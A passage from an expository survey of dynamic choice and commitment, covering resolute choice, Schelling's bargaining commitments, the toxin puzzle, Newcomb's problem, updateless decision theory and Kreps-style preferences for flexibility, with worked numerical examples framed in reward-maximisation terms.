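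Verbeek instead argues that people make plans because they are short of time, information and reasoning power, and because they make mistakes at the last minute. Ulysses can decide in the office to go straight home because he has grounds to distrust the judgement he will make when his friends call from the bar. When he gets there, his preference changes as he expected, so he has learned nothing new and has no reason to reconsider. This explains why a plan can justify an act without a rope or a fine to enforce it. It is also a better account than the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's suggestion that a genuine decision makes the alternative unavailable. As Verbeek says, if that were true, deciding would always cure weakness of will.

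Critics object that an agent cannot create a reason for doing something just by deciding to do it. Verbeek answers with the example of a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to give it to Peter if a coin lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. If it lands tails, fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane, but it would have required her to give it to Peter if she had assigned the sides the other way round. The example shows that decisions sometimes create reasons, but this reason comes from fairness to another person, so it does little to show that the potential addict owes anything to her earlier self.

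Verbeek's case for Ulysses therefore depends mostly on distrust of his later judgement, and Thoma replies to this too. If the agent's underlying desires have not changed and her later preference misrepresents them, she should resist simply because resisting serves those desires, and an elaborate theory of resolutions is redundant. That seems right as a standard for judging the act, but a plan may still be the only practical way to meet it for someone outside the bar who cannot tell which of two judgements is mistaken. Thoma allows one special case in which resoluteness matters in its own right. An agent's desires may leave open which of several preference rankings to adopt, and sticking to one can then save her from an outcome that is worse on all of them. In her thesis, *Advice for the Steady* (2017), she argues more generally that the core requirements of decision theory apply only to agents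 who want their choice dispositions to be stable.

Resoluteness can also require someone to carry out an intention when there is nothing left to gain from it, which many people find hard to accept. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness, and the money arrives before it is time to drink. Someone who expects to see no point in drinking tomorrow will find it hard to form the intention tonight. Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational agent would form the intention and then drink, even though drinking by that point brings only illness. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about this but widely agree that people should resist some temptations.

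The entry also describes how Michael Bratman, whose theory of planning Verbeek builds on, has changed his position. Bratman had argued that a rational planner considers how she will see matters when the plan is complete and so avoids changes she will regret. He has more recently suggested that there may be rational pressure on her to change the tempting preference itself, in which case she would not have to act against a preference. Chrisoula Andreou, who wrote the entry, defends a more limited view. She thinks agents must avoid defeating their own concerns, and need to favour earlier intentions only when this is necessary to prevent such self-defeat.

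### One-way moves without a change of taste

An agent with constant preferences can also end up worse off if it cannot reverse its choices. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man, the self-torturer, who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. The highest settings would cause him excruciating pain that no amount of money would make acceptable to him. If he follows his preference every week, he ends at setting 1,000 with $10 million, and would gladly give up the money to be back at 0.

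His preferences form a loop, so no reward can reproduce them. If every setting had a number for the value of stopping there, each number would have to be higher than the one before. The number for 1,000 would then be higher than the number for 0, but he prefers stopping at 0 to stopping at 1,000. Changing the discounting would not help, since the loop concerns where he stops, not when he is paid.

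Foresight helps him, but it makes his choice depend on settings he has no intention of using. Suppose that he prefers the lower of two settings when they are at least 300 apart, and the higher one otherwise. From any setting above 700 he would go all the way to 1,000. At 700 he would foresee this and stop, because 1,000 is 300 settings higher. He would likewise stop at 400 to avoid 700, and at 100 to avoid 400. Starting from 0, he therefore moves up to 100 and stays there. But on a device with only 900 settings above zero, the same reasoning would stop him at 600, 300 and 0, so he would never start. Foresight also does not always protect against loops. Philosophers have constructed series of trades in which an agent with circular preferences pays and gets nothing in return, even though it anticipates every offer.

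Bratman's planner would choose an acceptable setting in advance and stop there. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman object that the man does not need a plan with a definite stopping point. They compare him to someone who browses the web instead of writing a memo. No single extra second of browsing prevents the memo from being finished, but enough of them together do. On their view, a person with a goal as vague as "finish in good time" or "avoid extreme pain" may pass up what would be best at a given moment, and is rational if they do so often enough. The person need not keep a resolution, but must judge single steps by what the whole series will add up to. The man could also pay somebody to lock the dial, for reasons other than an expected change in his tastes.

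In John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. Abraham may therefore reasonably set out. At the foot of the mountain the two options are still incommensurable, so he may reasonably turn back. But together these two reasonable choices lead to a definitely worse outcome than staying home, because Isaac now knows what his father was willing to do, and nothing can undo that.

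No reward can represent Abraham's values exactly. Neither staying at home nor turning back is better or worse than the sacrifice, so a reward would have to give all three the same number, but staying at home is better than turning back. An agent that maximised any reward on which staying at home beats turning back would still avoid the trap. If the sacrifice had a higher value than staying at home, the agent would set out and go through with it. If the sacrifice had a lower value, the agent would never leave. The reward would settle the choice between the sacrifice and staying at home, which Abraham's own values leave open. Bratman's requirement to keep to a plan does much the same without putting a number on either option.

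### Environments that change what the agent wants

Some environments change the people who enter them, as the drug changes the potential addict. An agent choosing between such environments must decide whether to rank them by its present preferences or its later ones. Verbeek describes Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repellent but predicts, from watching slightly older boys, that he will soon seek girls' company. It would be absurd for him to bind himself now to a life without them, because he has no reason to think his later judgement will be worse. What is good for him will have changed. The potential addict also expects to be content with what she will be doing, yet most people think she should follow her present preferences.

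These two cases differ in whether the person distrusts their later judgement, but sometimes the earlier judgement is the doubtful one. Thoma cites Andreou's example of a woman who resolves, after careful thought, to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her preference in the moment may be the better guide to what she cares about.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a further difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, can change a person's preferences and teach them something they could not have known beforehand. Paul argued that people cannot choose such experiences rationally by the ordinary method of imagining the possible lives and comparing the value of each. Thoma comments that this argument assumes that choosing rationally means choosing well for one's future self. Most people care somewhat about how they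 will later view a decision, but that is rarely all they care about.

Richard Pettigrew proposed a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which is to rank options by a weighted average of the values that one's different selves give them. Suppose that someone can settle in a city or a village. She now values city life at 8 and village life at 6. If she moves to the city she will come to value her life there at 7, and if she moves to the village she will come to value hers at 9. If her present self has weight w and her later self has the rest, then

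City = 8w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + w

Village = 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w

She should move to the city if w is above one half and to the village if it is below. The formula does not determine w. It also treats the villager's 9 and the city dweller's 7 as points on the same scale. If village life merely makes people more generous with their ratings, so that the 9 corresponds to only 4.5 on the city dweller's scale, the city is better for any w.

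"The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", Strotz wrote, and comparing the interests of one person's successive selves is no easier than comparing those of different people. He pictured a family of brothers in which the eldest survivor always controls the estate and dies at the end of the year. Each head of the family has reason to tie up the estate before his successor takes over, and an outsider cannot find out what "the family" wants by asking its current head.

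Strotz's practical suggestion was to trust people with decisions about the distant future and to worry about decisions that give them something immediately. He would let them bind themselves if the commitment began a couple of years later. This makes sense for a present-biased agent, who gives all later dates the same weight and so can compare them impartially. The suggestion helps less when environments change people's values. Someone deciding today where to live from 2030 is impartial between 2030 and 2031, but still judges the place by the tastes of a person who has never lived there. Strotz thought that the ethical questions were "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

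### One reward or several selves

An agent that maximises one reward with exponential discounting is always dynamically consistent. In the Bellman equation, the value it assigns to a later state in advance is the value it will assign on arriving there, so a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal in every state it leads to. Such an agent can have reasons to restrict its later options because of how other agents will respond, but not because of how it will choose. Someone who gives something up to remove their own later options, when nobody else is involved, is therefore not maximising a single reward of this kind.

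A modeller can describe one self at a time by treating the later self as part of the environment. For the present-biased agent at time 0, the later self's choice becomes a transition to the 6, which is worth 3 at that time. Paying for the commitment leads instead to the 10, which is worth 5. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, and it gives the correct price of 2 for the commitment. But the agent at time 1 needs a different process, in which the 6 is worth more than the 10. The reduction therefore works for each self when it acts, but not for the person made up of all these selves.

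Treating a person's selves at different times as players in a game connects these separate problems. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari did this in 1973, looking for plans that no self would want to depart from, given what the others do. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that work since Strotz had discussed inconsistency and commitment without directly addressing self-control. They modelled a person as an organisation in which a far-sighted planner tries to manage short-sighted doers. Sometimes behaviour can be described without the extra players. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same consumption plan and a single unchanging utility represents it.

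The alternative is to keep one agent and give it preferences over menus of options as well as outcomes. At time 0, the present-biased agent prefers the menu containing only the payoff of 10 to the menu containing both payoffs. Ranking menus by their optimal value cannot produce this preference, but defining preferences directly on menus can. Economists later used such preferences to model temptation without dividing the person into several selves.

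## Commitments that change what others do, from 1960

An agent whose tastes never change can still gain by giving up an option, if other people act differently once it is gone. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he came up with this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

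Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would then lose by buying at any price above $16,000; at $17,000, for example, he would lose $2,000. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale, and if he takes it, the buyer forfeits nothing.

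The tactic works only if the seller knows about the bet and the buyer cannot undo it. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The tactic can also fail when both sides use it. If the buyer and the seller each mail a binding final offer before receiving the other's, neither can accept the other's terms and there is no sale.

### The burned bridge

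Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described a commitment as a move by which a player visibly and irreversibly lowers some of their own payoffs. Lowering some payoffs and raising none can leave the player better off. A heavy penalty for paying blackmail, for example, can protect the potential victim, and an army that burns the bridges behind it may discourage its enemy. With invented payoffs, the second example looks like this:

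| What happens | Defender | Invader |
|---|---|---|
| The invader stays away | 5 | 0 |
| The invader attacks and the defender retreats | 2 | 3 |
| The invader attacks and the defender fights | 1 | −1 |

If the bridge is standing, the defender will retreat from an attack, because retreating gives it 2 and fighting gives it 1. The invader foresees this and attacks. If the defender burns the bridge first, an attack would lead to a fight, and the invader would lose 1. The invader therefore stays away and the defender gets 5, which is 3 more than it would have got by keeping the bridge and retreating.

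A fine for retreating would also work if it were more than 1. With a fine of one half, the defender would still retreat and end up with 1.5 instead of 2. Burning the bridge is also a mistake if the invader is unlikely to notice. If the invader notices with probability q and otherwise attacks, the defender expects 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is more than 2 only if q is above one quarter.

This is consistent with the rule that adding an action to a Markov decision process never lowers its optimal value, because that rule assumes the transitions stay the same. With the bridge down, the invader stays away and the defender gets 5. Adding the action "retreat" without changing any transitions would help the defender if an attack came, but none comes, so its value is still 5. In the actual game, restoring the bridge also raises the probability of an attack from 0 to 1, and the defender's loss comes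 entirely from this change.

A modeller can repair the model by recording in the state whether the bridge is up or down. An attack is then certain in one case and impossible in the other, and "burn the bridge" is an ordinary first action:

V(start) = max{ V(up), V(down) } = max{ 2, 5 } = 5

The state must include everything the invader reacts to. If the defender can build a temporary bridge across the river during an attack, and the invader knows this, then "down" must be split into two states, with and without that option, which have different probabilities of attack. If the state is detailed enough, the problem still reduces to reward maximisation.

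Schelling did much the same for games. He took a game in which each side has two moves and one player can raise their payoff from 2 to 5 by committing in advance. He then listed every plan that combined a decision about commitment with a later move, which turned the two-by-two table of payoffs into one with 12 rows and 8 columns. Commitment appears in this larger table as part of an ordinary strategy. He warned that we can learn nothing about commitment by starting from such a table, because it no longer shows the order of moves or the means of communicating and enforcing promises. The tables also become enormous. He put the number of columns at more than 10¹⁰⁰ for a game in which each side has three moves and both players can commit themselves.

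Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that these examples led game theorists to change their methods. In the 1950s, most of them studied how much each coalition of players could guarantee itself, an approach that could not address who can commit to what. Reinhard Selten, and later David Kreps and Robert Wilson, developed solutions for games in which the order of moves matters.

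### When others respond to the policy itself

The repaired model still builds a prediction of the defender's policy into its transitions as if it were a fixed fact about the environment. It makes an attack certain when the bridge is up, but the invader attacks then because it expects a retreat. If it thought the defender would fight with a probability above three quarters, it would stay away. A defender known to fight regardless would therefore get 5 without burning the bridge, but the same policy is worth only 1 in the model.

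In the burned-bridge game this is usually harmless, because the invader sees the bridge and can only guess at the defender's character. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a case in which the other person can see the character too. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He promises a passing stranger a large reward for driving him home, but he can pay only when they get there. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he was home, so he knows he would not pay. The stranger can tell that he is lying and leaves him there.

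Suppose the ride is worth 10 to him and the reward costs him 4. A man who would pay ends up with 6, while this man gets 0. He cannot solve the problem by deciding to keep his promise because, as Parfit says, he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. An enforceable contract with a penalty of more than 4 would solve it, for the same reason that burning the bridge helped the defender. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Academian and Heighn describe a later version that decision theorists use as a test, in which the traveller is dying of thirst and the driver is selfish and an expert at reading faces.

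Kavka's toxin puzzle has the same structure, but the million dollars depends on what someone intends at midnight instead of on a promise. Kavka rules out side bets and other outside incentives, so nobody can win the money by making it harder to back out. The puzzle does not require perfect mind-reading. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) has a lie detector test the person's statement, and puts the accuracy of current methods at between 70 and 80 per cent. If the detector is right 75 per cent of the time for both true and false statements, someone who sincerely intends to drink has a three in four chance of the money, and someone who pretends has a one in four chance. Sincerely intending to drink therefore raises their expected winnings by $500,000. Wapner concludes that the action his model recommends is irrational, which makes the model useless to a rational player.

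An ordinary Markov decision process cannot represent these cases, because its transitions depend only on the current state and action. Up to midnight, a person who will drink the toxin and a person who will not may have been through the same states and taken the same actions. The model must then give both the same chance of the money, so its best policy is not to drink. Letting transitions depend on the whole history does not help, because the two people have the same history and differ only in what their policies prescribe for the following afternoon.

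*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning (2021)* defines environments that take the agent's policy as an input and can simulate it. In one example, the environment gives a reward of 1 after each action if the agent would have acted the same way had all its past rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise. Two agents with the same history can therefore take the same action and receive opposite rewards.

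One way to build such a predictor into a standard model is to add the agent's intention to the state, along with an action "resolve to drink". If resolving leaves the agent free to pour the toxin away, the optimal policy is to resolve, collect the money and pour it away. But an agent that expects to pour the toxin away has not formed the intention to drink it. Resolving therefore has to be a mental act that removes the option of pouring it away, as burning a bridge removes the option of retreat. Kavka's puzzle is about whether people can do this at will.

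The other way is to treat each complete policy as a single action, chosen once at the start. The modeller runs the predictor on every policy and records the result. The policy of drinking earns a million dollars and causes a day of illness, while the policy of not drinking earns nothing, so the agent chooses to drink. This always works for a finite problem, but 20 states with two actions in each already give more than a million policies that depend only on the state. It also loses the main advantage of the Bellman equation, since the best policy no longer has to be the best one in every state it leads to. On the afternoon when the agent is due to drink, pouring the toxin away is still worth more. An agent that maximises one reward is dynamically consistent only if the transitions do not depend on its policy.

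### Newcomb's problem with a chance to precommit

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. When the agent chooses, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty.

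Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes. Taking both boxes cannot change their contents and yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the contents are, so the theory recommends taking both. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. People who take one box do better on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

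If the agent can bind itself before the prediction to leave the transparent box behind, doing so affects the prediction, so a causal decision theorist would pay up to $979,000 to be bound. An hour after the prediction, the same agent would pay nothing to be bound, and if it was already bound, it would pay up to $1,000 to be released. Strotz's present-biased saver also wants a commitment early and resents it later, but the saver's ranking of the payoffs changes. The agent here always wants as much money as possible, but it can influence the prediction only before the prediction is made.

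An agent chooses correctly if its model includes whether it is bound, with a 99 per cent chance of a full box if it is bound and a 1 per cent chance if it is free. The second figure is correct only for an agent that takes both boxes when free. An agent that learns from experience cannot rely on a fixed figure. Suppose the agent mostly takes one box, and the predictor can read its policy but not its occasional experiments. The agent usually finds a million dollars in the box, and when it experiments it finds that taking both gives $1,000 more. It therefore switches to taking both, the predictor starts leaving the box empty, and the agent finds in further experiments that taking one box now gives it nothing.

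James Bell and colleagues generalised this in 2021. They call a policy ratifiable if its actions are still the best ones in the environment that the policy itself produces. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness (2026)* reports, they showed that agents which learn the values of actions can converge only to ratifiable policies. This rules out taking one box, which is optimal but not ratifiable.

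### Choosing a policy in advance

A resolute agent does not need to be bound. If it hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction, it can adopt the plan of taking one box and keep to it. But an agent that first hears of the problem after the prediction has no earlier plan to keep. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, covers this case too. The agent asks which policy would have been best according to the beliefs it held before it observed anything, and acts on that policy, whether or not it ever adopted it. With a predictor that is always right, the theories lead to these winnings:

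| | Can bind itself before the prediction | Knows of the problem in advance but cannot bind itself | Learns of the problem after the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | $1,000,000, less the cost of binding | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Resolute choice, with plans made by causal reasoning | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Policy chosen by its value before any observation | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

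The winnings do not show which theory is right. Parfit would say that the traveller has good reason to become trustworthy, but that paying the reward once he is home is still irrational. He rejects the principle that if it is rational to acquire a motive and would be irrational to lose it, acting on it cannot be irrational. His counterexample is the father in the robbery case, who is rational to take the drug but acts irrationally under its influence. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". The example refutes the principle, but it is weaker evidence about the traveller, because the drugged father cannot reason at all, while a traveller who pays may know exactly what he is doing and why he was offered the ride.

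Updateless agents also pay for benefits they know they will never receive. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent hands over $100 even after seeing the coin land tails, and gets nothing in return. Defenders correctly reply that the agent would have bound itself to pay if asked before the toss, but a critic can answer that it was not asked and now knows how the coin landed. Whether the agent pays also depends on which of its earlier beliefs it uses to evaluate the policy. If they date from a time when it had no idea how the world worked, it may be hard to say what they were.

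Schelling's example of crossed letters illustrates a different problem with choosing by policy. If a buyer and a seller both choose policies in advance, the buyer may commit to never paying more than $16,000 and the seller to never accepting less than $19,000. Choosing by policy does not determine which of them should give way. An updateless agent may also have to carry out a threat that failed to deter anyone, harming both sides.

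Comparing policies also poses a technical problem, because an agent has to work out what would happen if it followed a policy that it will not in fact follow. *Embedded Agency (2019)* gives the example of an agent that is part of the environment it reasons about and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about the results of each choice. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" true in formal logic, because it does not take the $10. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb guarantees that this circularity produces such a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5. The survey's open problems in decision theory include reasoning about such impossible alternatives and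 dealing with environments that contain copies or reliable predictions of the agent.

A causal decision theorist may reach the same policy by another route. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent cannot be sure that it is not the simulation. Suppose it assigns a probability of one half to being the simulation and cares about the money the real agent receives. Taking one box then causes a gain of $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and a loss of $1,000 if it is not, an average gain of $499,500. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics? (2024)* examines whether changing an agent's beliefs about its own location can justify the policy that is best in advance. This approach models the predictor as a second place where the agent acts, so the transitions again depend only on states and actions, although the agent can no longer tell which state it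 is in.

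## Preferences over sets of options, from 1964

The present-biased agent would give up reward to lose an option, and the defender gained by burning a bridge. In both cases, the value of a set of options depended on a forecast of what somebody would do later. The economist Tjalling Koopmans instead tried to describe a person who ranks sets of future opportunities directly, in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (Koopmans, 1962), which he published in a book in 1964. In the proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he later described his subject as "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". The flexibility might concern which goods to have at a given date, or how to spread the same goods over time.

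If people rank menus, an observer can try to infer from the ranking what they expect to want. Economists began trying to do this in the late 1970s. Others had already shown that part of the value of flexibility can be explained without a new kind of preference.

### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions with uncertain consequences. Suppose a council can dam a valley now or decide next year. The dam would be permanent. All figures are relative to leaving the valley alone, and there is no discounting. The dam brings a gain of 1 in the first year. In the second year it brings a gain of 12 or a loss of 8, with equal probability, depending on how much people value the valley by then.

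| | The council learns nothing in time | The council learns the second-year figure before deciding again |
|---|---|---|
| Dam now | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Wait | 2 | ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6 |

Without information, a council that waits will build in the second year, because the dam is worth 2 on average. With information, it will build only if the gain is 12. Arrow and Fisher used the name quasi-option value for what information adds to waiting. If d is the second-year gain from the dam, it equals

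E[ max(d, 0) ] − max( E[d], 0 ) = 6 − 2 = 4

The value of being able to use later information is never negative, because the council can always ignore the information. A council that plans with average figures finds the dam better by 1 and builds now. If it subtracts 4 from the dam's value for the lost chance to use the information, it finds waiting better by 3, which is the correct difference between 6 and 3. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible steps too readily.

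Uncertainty alone does not justify waiting. If the council could remove the dam at no cost, building now would be worth 1 + 6 = 7, and it should build. It should also build now if the information arrives only after a dam has been built, since waiting is then worth 2.

If the states of a Markov decision process record what the council knows, there is no need to subtract a quasi-option value from the value of building the dam, just as there was no need for such an adjustment to the walker's descent. The quasi-option value corrects for a model that leaves out the information the council may receive later.

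### Kreps's theorem

In the council's case, the modeller knows what the council is uncertain about. Kreps asked what an observer can infer just from a person's choices between menus.

Suppose someone books a restaurant today for a dinner several months away, and strictly prefers the menu {steak, salad} to either {steak} or {salad} alone. She seems unsure which dish she will want.

Kreps proved that this interpretation is always available if her ranking of menus is complete and transitive, there are finitely many options, and two conditions hold:

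- Monotonicity: a menu is at least as good as any menu that it contains.
- If adding the options in B to menu A makes no difference, adding them to a larger menu that contains A makes no difference either.

A ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when there is a list S of possible tastes, and a utility U(b, s) for each option b under each taste s, such that the person ranks menus by

V(A) = Σ over s in S of [ max over b in A of U(b, s) ]

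It is easy to check that the sum meets these conditions. Adding options cannot lower any of the maxima. If adding B to A leaves the sum unchanged, then no option in B beats the best of A under any taste, and this remains true when other options are added to the menu. Surprisingly, the converse also holds, so these weak conditions are enough to produce a list of tastes.

Suppose that an agent choosing between Wide and Narrow has two equally likely tastes. Under one, x is worth 10 and y is worth 6. Under the other, x is worth 2 and y is still worth 6. Then

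V(Wide) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8

V(Narrow) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6

The menu {y} is also worth 6, so Wide is strictly better than either option alone. Keeping y is worth 2 to the agent, because half the time it will take y and gain 4.

### What menu choices leave undetermined

These choices do not reveal how likely the agent thinks each taste is, because multiplying a taste's probability by some factor and dividing every utility under that taste by the same factor does not change the sum (Sadowski 2009, *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*).

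For example, suppose another agent expects with probability five sixths to value x at 6 and y at 3.6, and with probability one sixth to value x at 6 and y at 18. Wide is again worth ⅚ × 6 + ⅙ × 18 = 8, and {x} and {y} are each worth 6. The original agent expects to take y half the time, while this one expects to take y one time in six but to value it at 18 when it does. Both agents rank the menus identically, so someone who sees only the rankings cannot predict how often either agent will take y.

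Observing what people later choose from their menus can supply the missing information. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, study the choice of a menu together with the later choice from it. They also characterise agents who completely overlook some of the tastes they will later have. If the original agent overlooked the taste under which x is worth only 2, it would value both Wide and Narrow at 10, although Wide will give it 2 more on average.

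Sadowski's own solution is to let menus depend on news. In his example, a retailer agrees to a contract that either fixes the size of her order or lets her choose it later. News about consumer confidence arrives before she orders. She believes that demand will be high with probability two thirds if confidence is high and one third if it is low. Suppose that an observer tries to replace her beliefs by multiplying every probability of high demand by r and every probability of low demand by r′, while adjusting the utilities to compensate. The new probabilities must add up to 1 after either piece of news:

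⅔ r + ⅓ r′ = 1

⅓ r + ⅔ r′ = 1

The only solution is r = r′ = 1, so her beliefs can be uniquely inferred from her choices between contracts. If the news had no bearing on demand, the two equations would be the same and many beliefs would fit her choices.

This method assumes that news changes the retailer's probabilities but not how much she gains from ordering the right amount. Sadowski proves that this assumption places no restriction on her choices between contracts, which is convenient for a theorist but means that those choices cannot show the assumption to be false.

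Kreps's theorem does not determine the list of tastes either. In 2001, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, pointed this out with the example of a person who always prefers the longer of two menus. In a version with options a, b and c, either of these lists of three tastes produces that ranking:

| | Utilities under list 1 | Utilities under list 2 |
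|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| b | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| c | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus with one, two and three options are worth 1, 2 and 3 with list 1, and 3, 5 and 6 with list 2. The lists have no taste in common, because a person with any taste from list 1 cares about only one option and is indifferent between the others, while a person with any taste from list 2 is never indifferent between options.

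Dekel and colleagues solved the problem by putting lotteries on the menus. For example, one menu offers either a or a coin toss between b and c, and a second menu offers these and also a coin toss between a and b. Both menus are worth 2 with list 1, but with list 2 the first is worth 4.5 and the second 5, because the added coin toss is the best option under the middle taste. The person's ranking of the two menus therefore rules out one of the lists.

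Dekel, Lipman and colleagues proved that the list of tastes is essentially unique if every taste ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Such a list exists if the person's preferences meet continuity and similar technical conditions and she does not care whether she may also toss a coin between the options on her menu. In a 2007 correction, they strengthened the axioms for two more specific versions of the representation. Even with lotteries, her preferences over menus do not determine the probabilities of the tastes.

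Dekel and colleagues wrote the 2001 paper mainly to model people who cannot list everything that might happen. Someone who moves to another country may want a return ticket because she knows she has overlooked important possibilities, even though she cannot name them. The theorem implies that if she satisfies the axioms, she acts as if she had a complete list of the tastes she might have later, even though she has no complete list of possible events. Dekel and colleagues do not claim that she consciously foresees these tastes.

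### Flexibility in a Bellman equation

Kreps's agent chooses once from one menu, but in most environments each choice also determines which options remain for the next. *Preference for flexibility in infinite horizon problems* (2004) extended his approach to many periods, with an agent who ranks combinations of a choice today and a set of options tomorrow. Krishna and Sadowski (2010), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, found axioms under which an agent ranks such problems using a Bellman equation.

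Let every option on a menu M be a pair (c, M′), where c is what the agent consumes now and M′ is its menu for the next period. The agent discovers its current taste s′ just before it chooses, and the chance of each taste depends only on the previous taste s. The value of a menu is then

V(M, s) = Σ p(s′ | s) max over (c, M′) in M of [ u(c, s′) + γ V(M′, s′) ]

This is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the state records the menu and the taste. The agent values M′ for the options it may later want, with no bonus for long menus. A one-way move is a choice whose M′ lacks some earlier options.

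Suppose an agent in Wide currently has the taste under which x is worth 10, and must decide whether to give up y for the next period. Its taste will stay the same with probability q. In the next period, {x, y} will be worth 10q + 6(1 − q) on average and {x} will be worth 10q + 2(1 − q), so keeping y is worth 4(1 − q), discounted by one step. This is 2 for q = ½, as in the original calculation, and 0.4 for q = 0.9. An agent that currently prefers y gains 4q by keeping it. *Randomly Evolving Tastes and Delayed Commitment (2016)* studies this relationship between the persistence of tastes and the wish to postpone commitment.

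In the repeated problem, an observer can also separate the agent's beliefs from the intensity of its tastes, which was impossible with a single choice. In the simplest case, each taste has the same chance of occurring in every period, so a given menu for tomorrow is worth the same whatever the agent's taste today. An observer can therefore measure how strongly the agent wants x under each taste by how good a menu for tomorrow it would give up to get x. Krishna and Sadowski prove that the agent's preferences uniquely determine its beliefs, the relative intensities of its tastes and its discount factor.

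In the version published in 2014, Krishna and Sadowski let the uncertainty about tastes depend on an observable state of the world, which the agent believes to follow a Markov process. They also show that a stronger preference for flexibility corresponds to more spread-out beliefs. For example, if x in the original two-taste problem were worth 14 or −2 instead of 10 or 2, its average would still be 6. Narrow would still be worth 6, but Wide would rise from 8 to 10.

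A modeller has to add random tastes carefully. *Dynamic Random Utility (2019)* shows that a common empirical specification of random utility shocks can imply a negative option value, so that an agent seems to dislike keeping its options open. The equation also assumes the agent is content to let its later taste decide, which is not true of someone who expects to be tempted.

### Temptation and self-control

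Monotonicity fails for anyone who would rather not have a tempting option available. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who wants a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning but craves a hamburger by lunchtime. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go to one that serves both and resist the hamburger. Strotz's theory of changing preferences explains why she might avoid the hamburger but does not represent the effort of resisting it.

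Gul and Pesendorfer replaced monotonicity with a condition called set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the combined menu A ∪ B is no better than A and no worse than B. Together with the standard axioms of expected utility, this condition holds exactly when the person ranks menus by

V(A) = max over a in A of [ u(a) + v(a) ] − max over b in A of v(b)

Here u(a) is the value of a when it is the only option, and v(a) measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. Self-control lowers her utility by the difference between the highest v on the menu and the v of the option she chooses.

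The formula satisfies set betweenness. If one menu supplies both maxima for A ∪ B, then A ∪ B has the same value as that menu. Otherwise, suppose A supplies the best compromise and B the strongest temptation. Then A ∪ B is no better than A, which offers the same compromise with less temptation, and no worse than B, which has the same temptation with a worse compromise.

For Wide and Narrow, let u(x) = 10, u(y) = 6 and v(x) = 0. The value of each choice depends on how tempting y is:

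| | v(y) = 3 | v(y) = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Take x in Narrow | 10 | 10 |
| Take x in Wide | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Take y in Wide | 6 | 6 |

With v(y) = 3, the agent resists y, which subtracts 3 and makes Wide worth 7. With v(y) = 5, resisting would lose more value than it gains, so the agent takes y and Wide is worth 6. Narrow is worth 10 in both cases. Making y more tempting lowers the value of Wide until v(y) reaches 4, where the agent is indifferent between resisting and giving in. Above 4, Wide stays at 6.

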